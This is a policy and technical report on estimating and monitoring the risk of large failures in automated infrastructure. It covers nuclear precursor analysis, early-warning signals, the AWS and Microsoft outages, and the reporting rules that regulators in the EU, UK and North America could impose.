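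The analysis also allowed for failures with a shared cause. The storm was sending debris toward both generators' strainers, so analysts used data from environmental events, in which about 13% of strainer failures involve both strainers. Their method is a more detailed version of the beta-factor model.

Precursor analysis can also estimate the risk from problems that build up unnoticed. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have cracked nozzles, damage to the top of its reactor vessel and possible faults in its emergency cooling, none of which had yet caused an accident. The NRC estimated that the combination carried a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. Analysts look for such overlaps by checking what other equipment was out of service at the same time. They can miss some, because plants don't usually have to report the failure of one of several backups.

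### How much the precursor estimates depend on

Precursor analysis needs reliable reports and a good model. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) credits the program's success partly to a law that already required nuclear plants to report precursors, backed by on-site inspectors and severe penalties. Cloud companies' public incident reports leave out many near misses.

The plant models are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models omitted 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Real events can therefore reveal sequences that the modelers overlooked, but only after those events have happened. If system B's condition had never appeared even in a milder form, it would have produced no precursor.

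A few events can account for most of the estimated risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The Duane Arnold storm must be one of the two, since only two precursors exceeded 1 in 10,000. If that storm had passed a few miles away, the estimated risk for the decade would have been much lower, although the plants would have been no safer.

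Hunter found no significant increase in any group of precursors and concludes that the industry's risk management is effective. But with about seven precursors a year, these tests could easily miss a real increase. The latest three years had 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators, tying the highest three-year total in the program's history, yet the ten-year test for that group showed no significant trend. Longer comparisons are also difficult because the selection rules and models have changed so much that Sattison advises against inferring overall trends from the program's reports.

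### Rare-event simulation

A simulation can produce failures that have never happened, but almost all runs of an ordinary simulation end without a large failure. If a large failure has a one-in-a-million chance per run, estimating that chance to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs.

One shortcut, called splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. Suppose a grid has to pass through six stages of increasing overload to reach a blackout, and the chance of reaching each stage from the one before is 10%. The simulator saves the runs that reach a stage and starts new runs from those saved points. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a blackout probability of one in a million. Under ideal conditions, about 32,000 runs are enough for the same precision.

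Another method, importance sampling, makes faults artificially common and then corrects for their added frequency. If a fault normally occurs in 0.1% of runs, the simulator might trigger it in half of them and then give each run with the fault 1/500 of its normal weight.

These methods save computing time but can't make up for a mechanism missing from the simulator. If the engineers who model system B leave out the shared condition, even a billion runs will show one fault a year reaching users. If they include it, they have to supply the 2% figure themselves.

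Simulation is still useful for AI-run operations because a company can test its actual agent in a copy of the system, under failures too dangerous to create in the real one. Butler and Finelli show that fast testing helps most with software that acts rarely. If a program makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, a company could test 300 years of decisions in about three hours. The test cases would have to represent real conditions, and someone would have to judge whether each decision was right.

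### Conservative Bayesian methods

Engineers often have evidence about a system besides its failure record, such as its design and test results. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and argues for treating their confidence in it formally. A conservative Bayesian method does this by assuming the worst about everything the experts have not claimed.

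Suppose an expert is 95% confident that the yearly chance of a large failure is no more than 1%. In the worst case, the chance is exactly 1% if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%.

Now suppose the system runs for ten years without a large failure. It can't be certain to fail every year, so the worst case if the expert is wrong is now a yearly failure chance of about 10%. That is dangerous, but low enough that the system could have survived ten years by luck. In that case, Bayes' rule reduces the probability that the expert is wrong from 5% to 2%, and the chance of a large failure in the next year is about 1.2%.

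With no prior opinion, the same ten years gave a chance of about 9%. If the expert had been only 50% confident, the conservative method would give 3.6%. The result depends heavily on what the expert believed beforehand. If that confidence came from watching the system run smoothly during those ten years, the calculation counts them twice. The expert could avoid this by relying on other evidence, such as tests in which engineers deliberately disabled the automation.

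### Correlation and change over time

| Method | How it treats related failures | How it treats change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Assumes there are none | Assumes a constant rate |
| Extreme value theory | Analysts combine failures from one episode, which leaves less data | The curve can vary with load or season, but fitting it takes more data |
| Fault counts | Times in the log show which faults arrive together | Can reveal a change within weeks, unless logging changes too |
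| Precursor analysis | The model includes the shared causes and overlaps that analysts know about | Analysts update the model, which makes old and new results hard to compare |
| Rare-event simulation | Includes only the shared causes that engineers program in | Engineers can update the simulator and run it again |
| Conservative Bayesian methods | The version above treats each year as a separate trial | After a major change, the expert has to reconsider the claim and the record |

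Where logs already exist, counting faults takes the least work of these methods, and the counts respond fastest to change. Precursor analysis and simulation can reveal more about large failures but need a detailed model. Combining methods helps only if they don't all leave out the same cause.

### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

An operator might reasonably ignore plausible estimates that range from once in 25 years to once in 69,000 years, depending on whether the operator needs a forecast, a bound or a ranking.

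A forecast is an estimate of how often failures will happen, and it can be too high or too low. An insurer needs one to set a price. The bound of 0.3 failures a year means only that the record can't rule out a rate that high. It is not a forecast of three failures in the next decade. A ranking compares options and can be reliable even when the absolute figures are not.

Nuclear power has just enough history for a rough check of its forecasts. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. At one in 100,000 reactor-years, the usual target for new plants, the expected number would be 0.15. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, so the five represent three separate accidents. The chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 2,000 at that rate, and 19% at one in 10,000, the target for older plants. The record is strong evidence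 that the past worldwide rate was higher than one in 100,000. It doesn't show that today's plants miss their targets, because safety has improved since the earlier accidents.

Wheatley and colleagues say that nuclear risk models are mainly valuable for comparing designs and plans, as in the Duane Arnold analysis. The plant had portable emergency generators and pumps, and without them the estimated chance of core damage would have been about ten times as high. Nobody knew exactly how reliable this equipment was. The main analysis assumed that it failed three times as often as permanent equipment, and assuming ten times instead raised the estimate by only 57%. The NRC could therefore be fairly confident that the portable equipment was worth having, even though the estimate of absolute risk had a 20-fold range.

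A wide range can also be good enough for a decision. As with planned repairs, a backup that costs $1 million a year and prevents a $500 million failure is worth buying when the yearly chance of that failure is above 0.2%. An estimate of 0.5–5% is enough to justify buying it, because the whole range is above 0.2%. If the estimate is 0.02–2%, which includes values on both sides of that threshold, the operator should look for more evidence before deciding.

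The objection is right about single figures given without their assumptions. A company that reports a one-in-a-million risk from a model that leaves out shared failures may use that figure to justify cutting its spare capacity, and would then have been safer with no estimate. Rankings can fail for the same reason. If system A let 11 faults through in ten years and system B let 9 through, a ranking based on those records would put system B first, though the difference could be chance.

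## Which warning signs can be measured before a large failure?

An operator may be able to detect warning signs of a large failure even if it can't estimate how likely one is. A precursor is any measurable change that tends to come before such a failure, though nuclear regulators use the word more narrowly to mean a near miss. The precursors an operator should measure depend on which mechanism is making the system fragile.

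| Mechanism | What to measure | Data needed, and who holds them | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Control range left, and automated interventions per unit of load | Controller outputs and logs of retries and restarts, held by the operator or its software vendor | Similar signals predict failures of single machines. For large failures there are only accident reconstructions |
| Shrinking reserves | Capacity left after the largest plausible shared loss | Working capacity, peak demand and shared dependencies, split between the operator and its suppliers | Simulations and failover exercises |
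| Skill loss | Unaided performance, and time to takeover | Results of unannounced tests, held by employers and training centers | Experiments have measured skill, but not whether low scores predict large failures |
| Correlated models | Joint errors on past extremes | Old forecasts and outcomes, held by many separate operators and forecasting services | Measured for weather models and language models, but not as a predictor of outages |
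| Self-sustaining overload | Queue growth, and recovery time after an interruption | Queue lengths, timeouts and load tests, held by whoever runs the service | The mechanism is well documented, but alarm thresholds are largely untested |

### Choosing an alarm level

When a controller compensates for a growing fault, the alarm has to sound while the controller still has enough spare capacity for a bad week. In the server room with the clogging filter, a hot week uses 30 points of fan speed, and dust uses another 5 points each month. If a new filter takes a month to arrive, staff should order one in month 5, when 35 points are left.

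Operators should divide the number of interventions by the load. If restarts rise from 100 to 130 a week while traffic grows by 30%, the number of restarts per unit of traffic hasn't changed. If restarts stay at 100 a week while traffic halves, that number has doubled.

The useful measure of reserves is working capacity minus peak demand, minus the most capacity that one shared fault could disable. Suppose a service owns 120 servers, 10 are out for maintenance, peak demand needs 80, and one bad update could disable 25. The service appears to have 40 spare servers, but only 5 are left after subtracting those in maintenance and those the update could disable. Grid operators also have to choose the right quantity to measure. Albustami and Taha look at the voltage at each plant's protective relay, which is not part of the usual measure of how much more load a grid can carry.

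The time operators need to take over from automation means little unless we also know how fast a failure develops. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) calculates that the Iberian grid went from a secure state to collapse in about 78 seconds, and that for about 19 of those seconds the voltage rose by roughly 0.9 kilovolts a second. At that speed, an alarm set 5 kilovolts below a plant's limit would sound less than six seconds before the plant disconnected, so it would be useful only if it triggered an automatic response.

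A fairly small sample can reveal that two models tend to fail together. Suppose two demand models each miss badly on 8 of 20 past extreme days. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss on about 3 of those days, and the chance of both missing on 7 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. The 20 days should be ones that neither model trained on, and they have to come from separate events, since several days of one heat wave provide little more evidence than one day.

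### Recovery time before an overload

Recovery time can reveal a risk of self-sustaining overload that ordinary performance figures don't show. This table shows roughly how long a service takes to recover after stopping for a minute. As in the earlier example, the service can process 1,000 requests a second, and its users' programs try each request up to three times.

| User requests per second | Load in normal running | Time to clear the queue |
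|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 1.5 minutes |
| 250 | 25% | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 30% | 9 minutes |
| 320 | 32% | 24 minutes |
| 340 | 34% | Never, without help |

Users would notice no difference between these loads on a normal day. An operator that ran this test every month would see recovery slow sharply well before it became impossible.

But the interruption has to be long enough to make requests time out. If the service stops for only one second, no request waits the two seconds it takes to time out, so there are no retries and the queue clears almost at once at every load in the table. Small everyday disturbances therefore don't reveal the danger, and the operator has to create a longer interruption deliberately, preferably in a copy of the service or at a quiet time.

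### Critical slowing down

In some other systems, the response to small disturbances can reveal warning signs. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, drew on several fields to suggest that many kinds of system show similar signs as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they shift suddenly to a different state. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which the system takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks.

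If you nudge a ball in a bowl, it rolls back to the middle. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and once the bottom is flat it doesn't return at all. Similarly, as a real system approaches a tipping point, the effects that restore normal conditions gradually weaken relative to those that push the system away from them. At the tipping point, the two cancel out.

If random shocks already disturb a system, operators can track how quickly it recovers without disturbing it deliberately. Suppose that at each measurement, a fraction *a* of the previous deviation from normal remains, and a random shock with variance *s*² is added to it. Then *a* is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between consecutive readings, and the variance of the readings is *s*²/(1 − *a*²). Slower recovery means a larger *a*, so both the autocorrelation and the variance increase.

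| Autocorrelation (*a*) | Measurements until half of a shock is gone | Variance, if *s*² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The best experimental evidence for measurable warning signs comes from ecology. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, while monitoring a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

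### Tests on power grids

Power grids are good candidates for this method. Random changes, such as those in wind and solar output, constantly disturb a grid, and synchronized sensors record its response (Hines, 2017). *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth, 2012) reports signs of slowing down in a simple one-generator model and in data from the August 10, 1996 blackout in the western United States. The method needs no detailed model of the grid, but data from one blackout can't establish how often the same pattern appeared on days when nothing went wrong.

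Some grid measurements give much better warning than others. In *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013), Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues worked out the expected signals for three small grid models. Autocorrelation rose early enough to give useful warning in only a few quantities, but voltage variance consistently gave good warning of voltage collapse. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) reports that voltage variance and line-current autocorrelation were the most useful signals, while those from generator speeds were generally too weak to act on.

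*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) explains that a complex system can lose stability in one respect while staying stable in others. A sensor that mainly records the stable aspects may show nothing until the system is very near the tipping point, so a lack of warning signals doesn't prove that a system is safe.

Acting on a real warning can also do harm. The swings before the Iberian blackout were a sign that the grid was recovering poorly from disturbances. Operators reconnected 11 lines to calm the swings, but this also worsened the excessive voltage, as *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes. An operator that tracked only the swings would have concluded that the grid was getting safer.

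### Failures without slowing down, and false alarms

Critical slowing down occurs only when a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point gradually. A sudden shock, such as a bad update that disables a third of the servers, can tip a system that is still recovering normally from small shocks. A system can also tip because conditions change too quickly for it to keep up. In a mathematical model of this second kind of failure, *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) finds that variance and autocorrelation rise, but late.

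False alarms are just as serious a problem. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favorable assumptions. The rarer the failures, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose an operator checks an indicator every month, and it detects 90% of approaching failures but gives a false alarm in 5% of other months. If a large failure comes once in ten years, the operator can expect about six false alarms and 0.9 correct ones per decade, so only about 13% of the alarms will be real.

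*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compares honeybee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, a kind of comparison most grid studies lack. Models of bee colonies showed that critical slowing down should occur before collapse. Real hive temperatures did show such trends, but the trends barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from the survivors. A fall in average temperature did so slightly better. The paper separates three questions: whether a signal should exist, whether it can be detected, and whether it predicts failure. Grid research has made good progress on the first two but has much less evidence on the third.

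### How automation changes the signal

Automation can remove critical slowing down from the output while the underlying system gets worse. Suppose that without a controller, 50% of each deviation would remain at the next measurement. A controller removes another 30% of the original deviation, leaving 20%, so the output has an autocorrelation of 0.2. The equipment then deteriorates until 95% of each deviation would remain without the controller. If the controller still removes 30%, the autocorrelation rises to 0.65, and anyone tracking it would notice. But if the controller adapts and removes 75%, the autocorrelation stays at 0.2 and the variance doesn't change either. The deterioration is then visible only in the controller's corrections, which are typically 2.5 times as large as before.

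This is a reason to apply these tests to the corrections as well as the output. A learned controller that keeps retuning itself is more likely to hide the signal than one with fixed settings. A software update can cause a false alarm by making output more variable without making the system less safe. Cloud companies record far more data than beekeepers, but they change their software so often that a baseline may soon be useless.

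Outage statistics have a similar weakness. *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) proposes watching the exponent that describes how quickly outages become rarer as they get larger, and uses the Texas power crisis of February 2021 as a case study. If automation prevented most small outages in Texas but no large ones, the exponent would fall, even though a large blackout had become no more likely.

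### Would an alarm have helped AWS or Microsoft?

Warning signs look much clearer after an outage than before it. So a fair test of a warning sign uses a rule the company could have written beforehand, and counts every alarm the rule would have raised, including those on days without an outage.

AWS reported that one of the programs that update its DNS records had "unusually high delays" right before the fault. The company could have measured these delays. But suppose the programs apply 1,000 updates a day and an alarm sounds for the slowest one in 1,000. Engineers would get an alarm every day, and in a year with one such outage, 364 of the 365 alarms would be false. The engineer who got the real one would probably have had little time to act and wouldn't have known what was about to happen.

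The same threshold could have been useful if, instead of triggering a call to an engineer, it had made a program that was running unusually late stop and check whether its plan was still current. A false alarm would then have wasted almost no time or effort. Engineers could have recognized that an old check may no longer be valid without foreseeing this exact fault.

Queue growth could have given a more useful warning later in the outage. A backlog of network settings began to build up at 5:28 a.m., 53 minutes before delays increased. AWS has since said it will limit new work in such systems based on queue length. For the load balancers, faster detection alone would have saved little time, because engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes to disable automatic failover after monitoring detected the failing health checks.

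Microsoft had much more time. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved to a gateway that was already short of capacity. Staff could have seen both the move and the shortage. They might have been able to move Teams back before the American peak, since EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) reports that Teams could use a second gateway.

Whether an alarm would have been credible depends on how often capacity is this low when Teams traffic moves. Suppose capacity is this low on 20 days a year and Teams traffic moves on 30, independently. An alarm for either condition would sound on about 48 days a year, and an alarm for both together on fewer than two. Operators could easily take the second alarm seriously. However, Microsoft considers the combination normal, so it may occur far more often than in this example.

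Choosing that exact combination because it came before this outage would be hindsight, but Microsoft already had a reason to watch for high load and low capacity. *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* (Hill, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed its January outage on both, along with another company's network problem. Microsoft could write a rule based only on the January outage and count how many alarms it would have raised before November 12. Staff could use a rule that raised two alarms in that time, but they would have learned to ignore one that raised 200.

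A direct measure of spare capacity might have been falsely reassuring. In the earlier made-up version of this outage, 86 servers carried 6,600 units of traffic, or about 77 each, and the defect made each one lock up above 75. If Microsoft's tests had suggested a limit of 100, the gateway would have appeared to have 23% of its working capacity to spare when it was already overloaded.

### Defects with no symptoms

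Measures of compensation are the best-tested precursors, but most tests cover parts such as disks and servers, not whole regions. Reserve margins also have good support from simulations and exercises, as long as engineers include the right shared losses and know the equipment's true limits. On grids, voltage variance is a promising warning sign of gradual voltage collapse. Operators could also start measuring unaided skill, joint model errors and recovery time now. These are plausible precursors, but it is still unknown how well they predict large failures.

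A latent defect may give no warning signs. The timing flaw at AWS, for example, may have produced no symptoms until the night it caused the outage. If tasks in Microsoft's gateway had queued slightly longer at earlier daily peaks, that would have been a clue, but it is unclear whether they did.

Operators can still measure how much they have tested. For each type of server, they could record the highest load it has handled in a realistic test and compare that with the load it would carry if other servers failed. In Microsoft's case, the gap would have shown that the newer servers with more cores needed testing, although such a gap wouldn't predict when an outage will happen.

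## What could regulators require operators to measure and report?

Operators and their suppliers own most of the data behind these warning signs and rarely publish it, but governments can require them to report more. Several laws already require companies to report failures and test their defenses, but most reporting starts when service suffers. Operators usually don't have to report a fault that software corrects in time.

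### What current rules capture

In the EU, financial firms follow DORA, which also created their register of suppliers. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers threats such as storms and sabotage. British financial regulators require firms to set impact tolerances, the maximum disruption they could accept to an important service. A separate British regime covers critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In most of the US and Canada, operators of high-voltage grids follow standards from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

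| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Faults that automation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | In force since January 2025 | Reports of major technology incidents | Not if service was unaffected |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Reports of incidents that caused, or could cause, severe disruption | Voluntary reports of near misses |
| Critical Entities Directive | In force through national laws. Countries had until July 2026 to list the critical entities | Reports of incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service, or could | Only if they could have been serious |
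| EU AI Act | Infrastructure duties postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Reports of serious harm | In the system's logs, but not reported |
| UK impact tolerances | Fully in force since March 2025 | Tests of severe scenarios | No |
| UK critical third parties | In force since January 2025, for suppliers the Treasury designates | Tests, and reports of serious incidents | Only if they could have been serious |
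| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Reports of incidents with significant actual or likely impact | Disputed |
| NERC standards | In force | Reserves, training and reports of large events | Partly, through separate counts |

One DORA provision could expose a recurring fault. If two or more smaller incidents within six months have the same apparent cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident, a firm must treat them as one. But an event counts as an incident only if it harmed data or services.

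Thresholds based on duration also exclude many of the failures that automation repairs. Under NIS2's detailed rules, a complete outage of a cloud service counts as significant if it lasts more than 30 minutes. Software that always restored service within 25 minutes would keep a provider below that threshold, however often the service failed.

NERC comes closest to counting corrected faults. Its event reports cover only large disturbances, such as voltage that stays at least 10% above or below normal for 15 minutes. Spain's voltage was that far off for only 16 seconds before the blackout. But NERC also collects data on major power lines that disconnect and automatically reconnect within a minute. When a protective relay disconnects equipment, the owner has to check whether it acted correctly. With these requirements, an entire industry can keep count of automated interventions.

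### Britain's dispute over near misses

Current British rules require operators to report only incidents that significantly disrupt their services. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the new law would also cover incidents that could cause such disruption. Operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the bill returns to the House of Lords on December 7. Even after it passes, the reporting duties will need secondary legislation.

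Law firms differ on what the duty covers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* interprets it as including near misses. BCLP describes a test requiring that the impact was, is or is likely to become significant.

Suppose a power company's control server crashes and the backup takes over in three seconds. Most engineers would call this a near miss, because the control room would have been unable to monitor the grid if the backup had failed too. But once the backup is working, a significant impact is no longer likely, so on the narrower reading the company doesn't have to report the crash, and more effective automation means fewer reports.

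### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act doesn't forbid fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system. Where relevant, the system must also have built-in limits that it can't override.

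These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

High-risk systems must log events automatically, so a regulator could find corrected faults by requesting the logs. But companies have to report an incident only after serious harm, which for infrastructure means "serious and irreversible disruption".

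These duties may not apply to many operations tools. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as fire alarm controls in a data center. An AI agent that keeps a cloud service running might not qualify, even though its failure could do more damage.

### Financial authorities and AI suppliers

Impact tolerances concern what disruption a firm could survive, so they reflect fragility better than a count of past incidents does. For example, a bank might decide that its customers could manage without payments for a day, then test whether it could restore payments within that time after losing a data center. DORA similarly requires yearly tests of continuity plans, including the switch to backup systems. The weakness of the British approach is that firms set their own tolerances and choose most of the scenarios,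 so they can pick ones they expect to pass.

Financial authorities increasingly worry that many firms could lose the same AI supplier at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that AI could increase dependence on a few suppliers and the risk that firms trade in the same direction. In October 2025 it reported that authorities had only begun to monitor these risks and lacked good data. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three AI model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named.

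In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated no critical third parties in the regime's first year. It urged the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

Designating a supplier gives regulators power over it but doesn't give banks an alternative. A stress test could do more to reduce fragility if each bank had to show how it would operate for several days without its main AI model.

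### Counting corrections and near misses

Regulators could counter masking most directly by requiring operators to report what their automation does. Each quarter, an operator could report its restarts, failovers and other automated interventions, along with the load its system carried. It could also confidentially report near misses, such as a fault that used up most of a reserve.

Operators can easily count interventions where logs exist, but writing a report on each one would take too much time. At ten minutes each, reports on the 1.5 million incidents that Microsoft's agent had processed by August would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work for one person.

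An operator could lower its count by logging 50 restarts as one event or calling them planned maintenance. Inspectors could discourage this by checking the figures against a random sample of raw logs. Without such checks, operators may report few incidents even when the law requires it. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) notes that existing British rules have often produced only low double-digit numbers of incident reports a year, and that regulators have learned crucial details from the press. The UK government says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year before September 2025. Many of these may have hit organizations the rules don't cover, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many reports are missing.

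Aviation has a better record of getting near misses reported. US pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. When Denmark introduced confidential, largely penalty-free reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900.

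The 60-fold increase in reports did not mean that the controllers were doing their jobs 60 times worse. A regulator that ranked companies by their number of near-miss reports would therefore punish those that report honestly. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

US nuclear plants, by contrast, must report precursors by law. Regulators of automated systems could combine the two approaches. They could require operators to report counts, since software can produce them and inspectors can check them. Near-miss reports depend on someone explaining what almost happened, so protecting that person from punishment matters more than a legal duty to report.

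### Reserves after a shared loss

NERC already requires grid operators to hold enough reserve to replace the largest single loss of supply they identify through modeling. Regulators could extend this rule to losses with a shared cause, such as a bad update that disables every plant with the same controller. Cloud companies could report what would still work if they lost a region, and banks could do the same for the loss of an AI supplier.

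Operators would need to know their working capacity, peak demand and shared dependencies. The analysis should be fairly cheap, but filling any gap it reveals could be very expensive. Operators who set their own scenarios could choose a mild loss of a shared dependency, so regulators should set at least some of the scenarios.

Regulators also need to compare different operators' reports. Suppose two neighboring grids each hold 1,000 megawatts of reserve and count on another 500 from each other. A storm then disables 1,200 megawatts of generation in each. Each grid appears to have 300 megawatts to spare, but together they have only 2,000 megawatts of reserve to cover losses of 2,400. Kentucky's utilities had a similar problem with shared reserves during Winter Storm Elliott.

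### Unaided takeover tests

Regulators could require operators to give staff unannounced tests without their usual automation, to find out whether those staff have lost skill or awareness. Inspectors would record how long staff took to diagnose a problem and whether they made it worse. NERC already requires simulator training in emergency operations for staff who control the most critical parts of the grid, but that training can't replace unannounced tests.

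Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring service after a failure, so a takeover test is useful for that task, but not for tasks that nobody could do by hand.

Testing 60 people for four hours twice a year would take 480 hours of their time and add simulator and examiner costs. A company could game the tests by sending its best crew or rehearsing a scenario it knew was coming. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the people, the scenario and the day at random.

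Testing a small number of crews is better for finding serious weaknesses than for certifying that staff are ready. If 12 randomly chosen crews all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

### Extremes that developers have not seen

Regulators could require operators to test learned models on extreme events that were not in the training data. For these tests to address the risk that many models fail together, the regulator would have to compare errors across operators as well as score each model.

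Events the developers haven't seen are hard to find, because most weather and market history is public. A developer could retrain a copy of the model without the worst events in its training data, as Sun and colleagues did with hurricanes. But retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and it tests the copy instead of the model in use. A regulator could instead keep a secret set of simulated extremes, or use new events as they occur. Running a finished model on them would take little compute, but the simulated events may contain errors.

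Developers could defeat a secret test by taking it repeatedly. If each version of a poor model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, a developer who submits 50 slightly different versions has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Regulators would have to limit the number of attempts and replace the test events regularly.

### Limits on what automation can remove

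To stop a repair system from turning a false alarm into an outage, regulators could require operators to limit how much capacity software may take out of service at once. AWS planned such a limit for its load balancers after the October 2025 outage.

Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70 to carry its traffic. The table compares software that can remove any number of servers with software that can remove at most 20.

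| Event | No limit | Limit of 20 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks wrongly fail 50 working servers | 50 servers remain, and at least 29% of requests fail | 80 working servers remain, and every request succeeds |
| 25 servers break | 75 working servers remain, and every request succeeds | 5 broken servers stay in use, and about 6% of requests fail |
| 50 servers break | 50 working servers remain, and at least 29% of requests fail | 30 broken servers stay in use, and about 38% of requests fail |

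The limit helps when alarms are false but does harm when failures are real. The right level depends on how often each happens, which an operator can estimate from its own logs. Because a single limit for all operators would probably be wrong, a regulator could instead require each one to choose a limit, test it, and report every time the software reaches it.

A company could comply with the rule without reducing the danger by splitting its automation into several programs, each with its own limit. If five programs can each remove 20 of 100 servers, together they can remove all of them. AWS's limit applies to each load balancer separately, so it doesn't by itself cap the total that many of them could remove at once. Such a limit also wouldn't suit a power plant's protective relays, which have to disconnect equipment to save it.

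### Independent access to outage data

Outsiders mostly learn about cloud outages from the companies involved. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an issue has broad and significant customer impact, which excludes smaller outages and near misses. It lists 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025, little more than one a year.

An independent investigator with access to change logs could test whether rushed patches caused the November 2026 outages or whether several companies had missed a dependency they shared. In aviation, the NTSB is independent of the FAA, which regulates airlines, so it could put the main blame for the Comair crash on the FAA.

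Britain is considering a related power for AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment tabled on October 19 would help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

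This is a reasonable concern, but an accident investigator needs much less power than that. A law could grant investigators access only after an outage above a certain size, and only to the records needed to explain it. Reports of near misses could stay in the confidential system.

Access to records helps regulators only if the records exist. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, who interviewed Australian infrastructure operators, warn that regulation assumes that investigators can see the systems and reconstruct their behavior. When staff use unapproved AI tools, a company can look compliant without having the records to prove it. Companies could also delete logs too soon. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months, so if a fault takes a year to build up, the records of how it began could already be gone. Storing logs for longer costs more, but operators could keep daily counts for years and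 detailed logs for less time.

### Cost and deadlines

The UK government estimates that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will cost less than £150 million a year, while cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion. At those figures, preventing about 1% of the damage would cover the bill's cost. But the cost estimate doesn't include the requirements above, and much of the damage falls on businesses the bill doesn't cover.

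Duplicate reports add an avoidable burden. A company may have to report one cloud failure to several authorities, using a different form for each. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, and Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) describes further proposals to amend NIS2 and simplify compliance.

Short deadlines can also produce wrong explanations. Microsoft's account of its November outage changed within days. A 24-hour notice is useful for warning others, but regulators should base their statistics on a later report.

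### Targets that distort behavior

Operators may meet a regulator's target without improving the system. For example, if a regulator fined any company whose automated interventions rose by 20%, the easiest response might be to make the software wait longer before restarting a faulty program. That would reduce the number of interventions, but more faults would reach customers.

Regulators can reduce this incentive by using intervention counts to decide where to inspect, and reserving fines for false or missing reports. Some incentive would remain, because companies also want to avoid inspections. Occasional inspections of companies with good figures would help, since a sudden fall in interventions may mean that someone changed the definition of an intervention.

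### Secrecy and expertise

A central collection of reserve levels and near misses would be valuable to attackers, although counts reveal less than a map of dependencies. NASA removes identifying details from aviation reports before releasing them, but this is harder with infrastructure. If a country has only one grid operator, readers can identify it even without its name. Regulators may have to publish some results only as national totals or after a delay. According to Telecompaper, Britain plans to restrict international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

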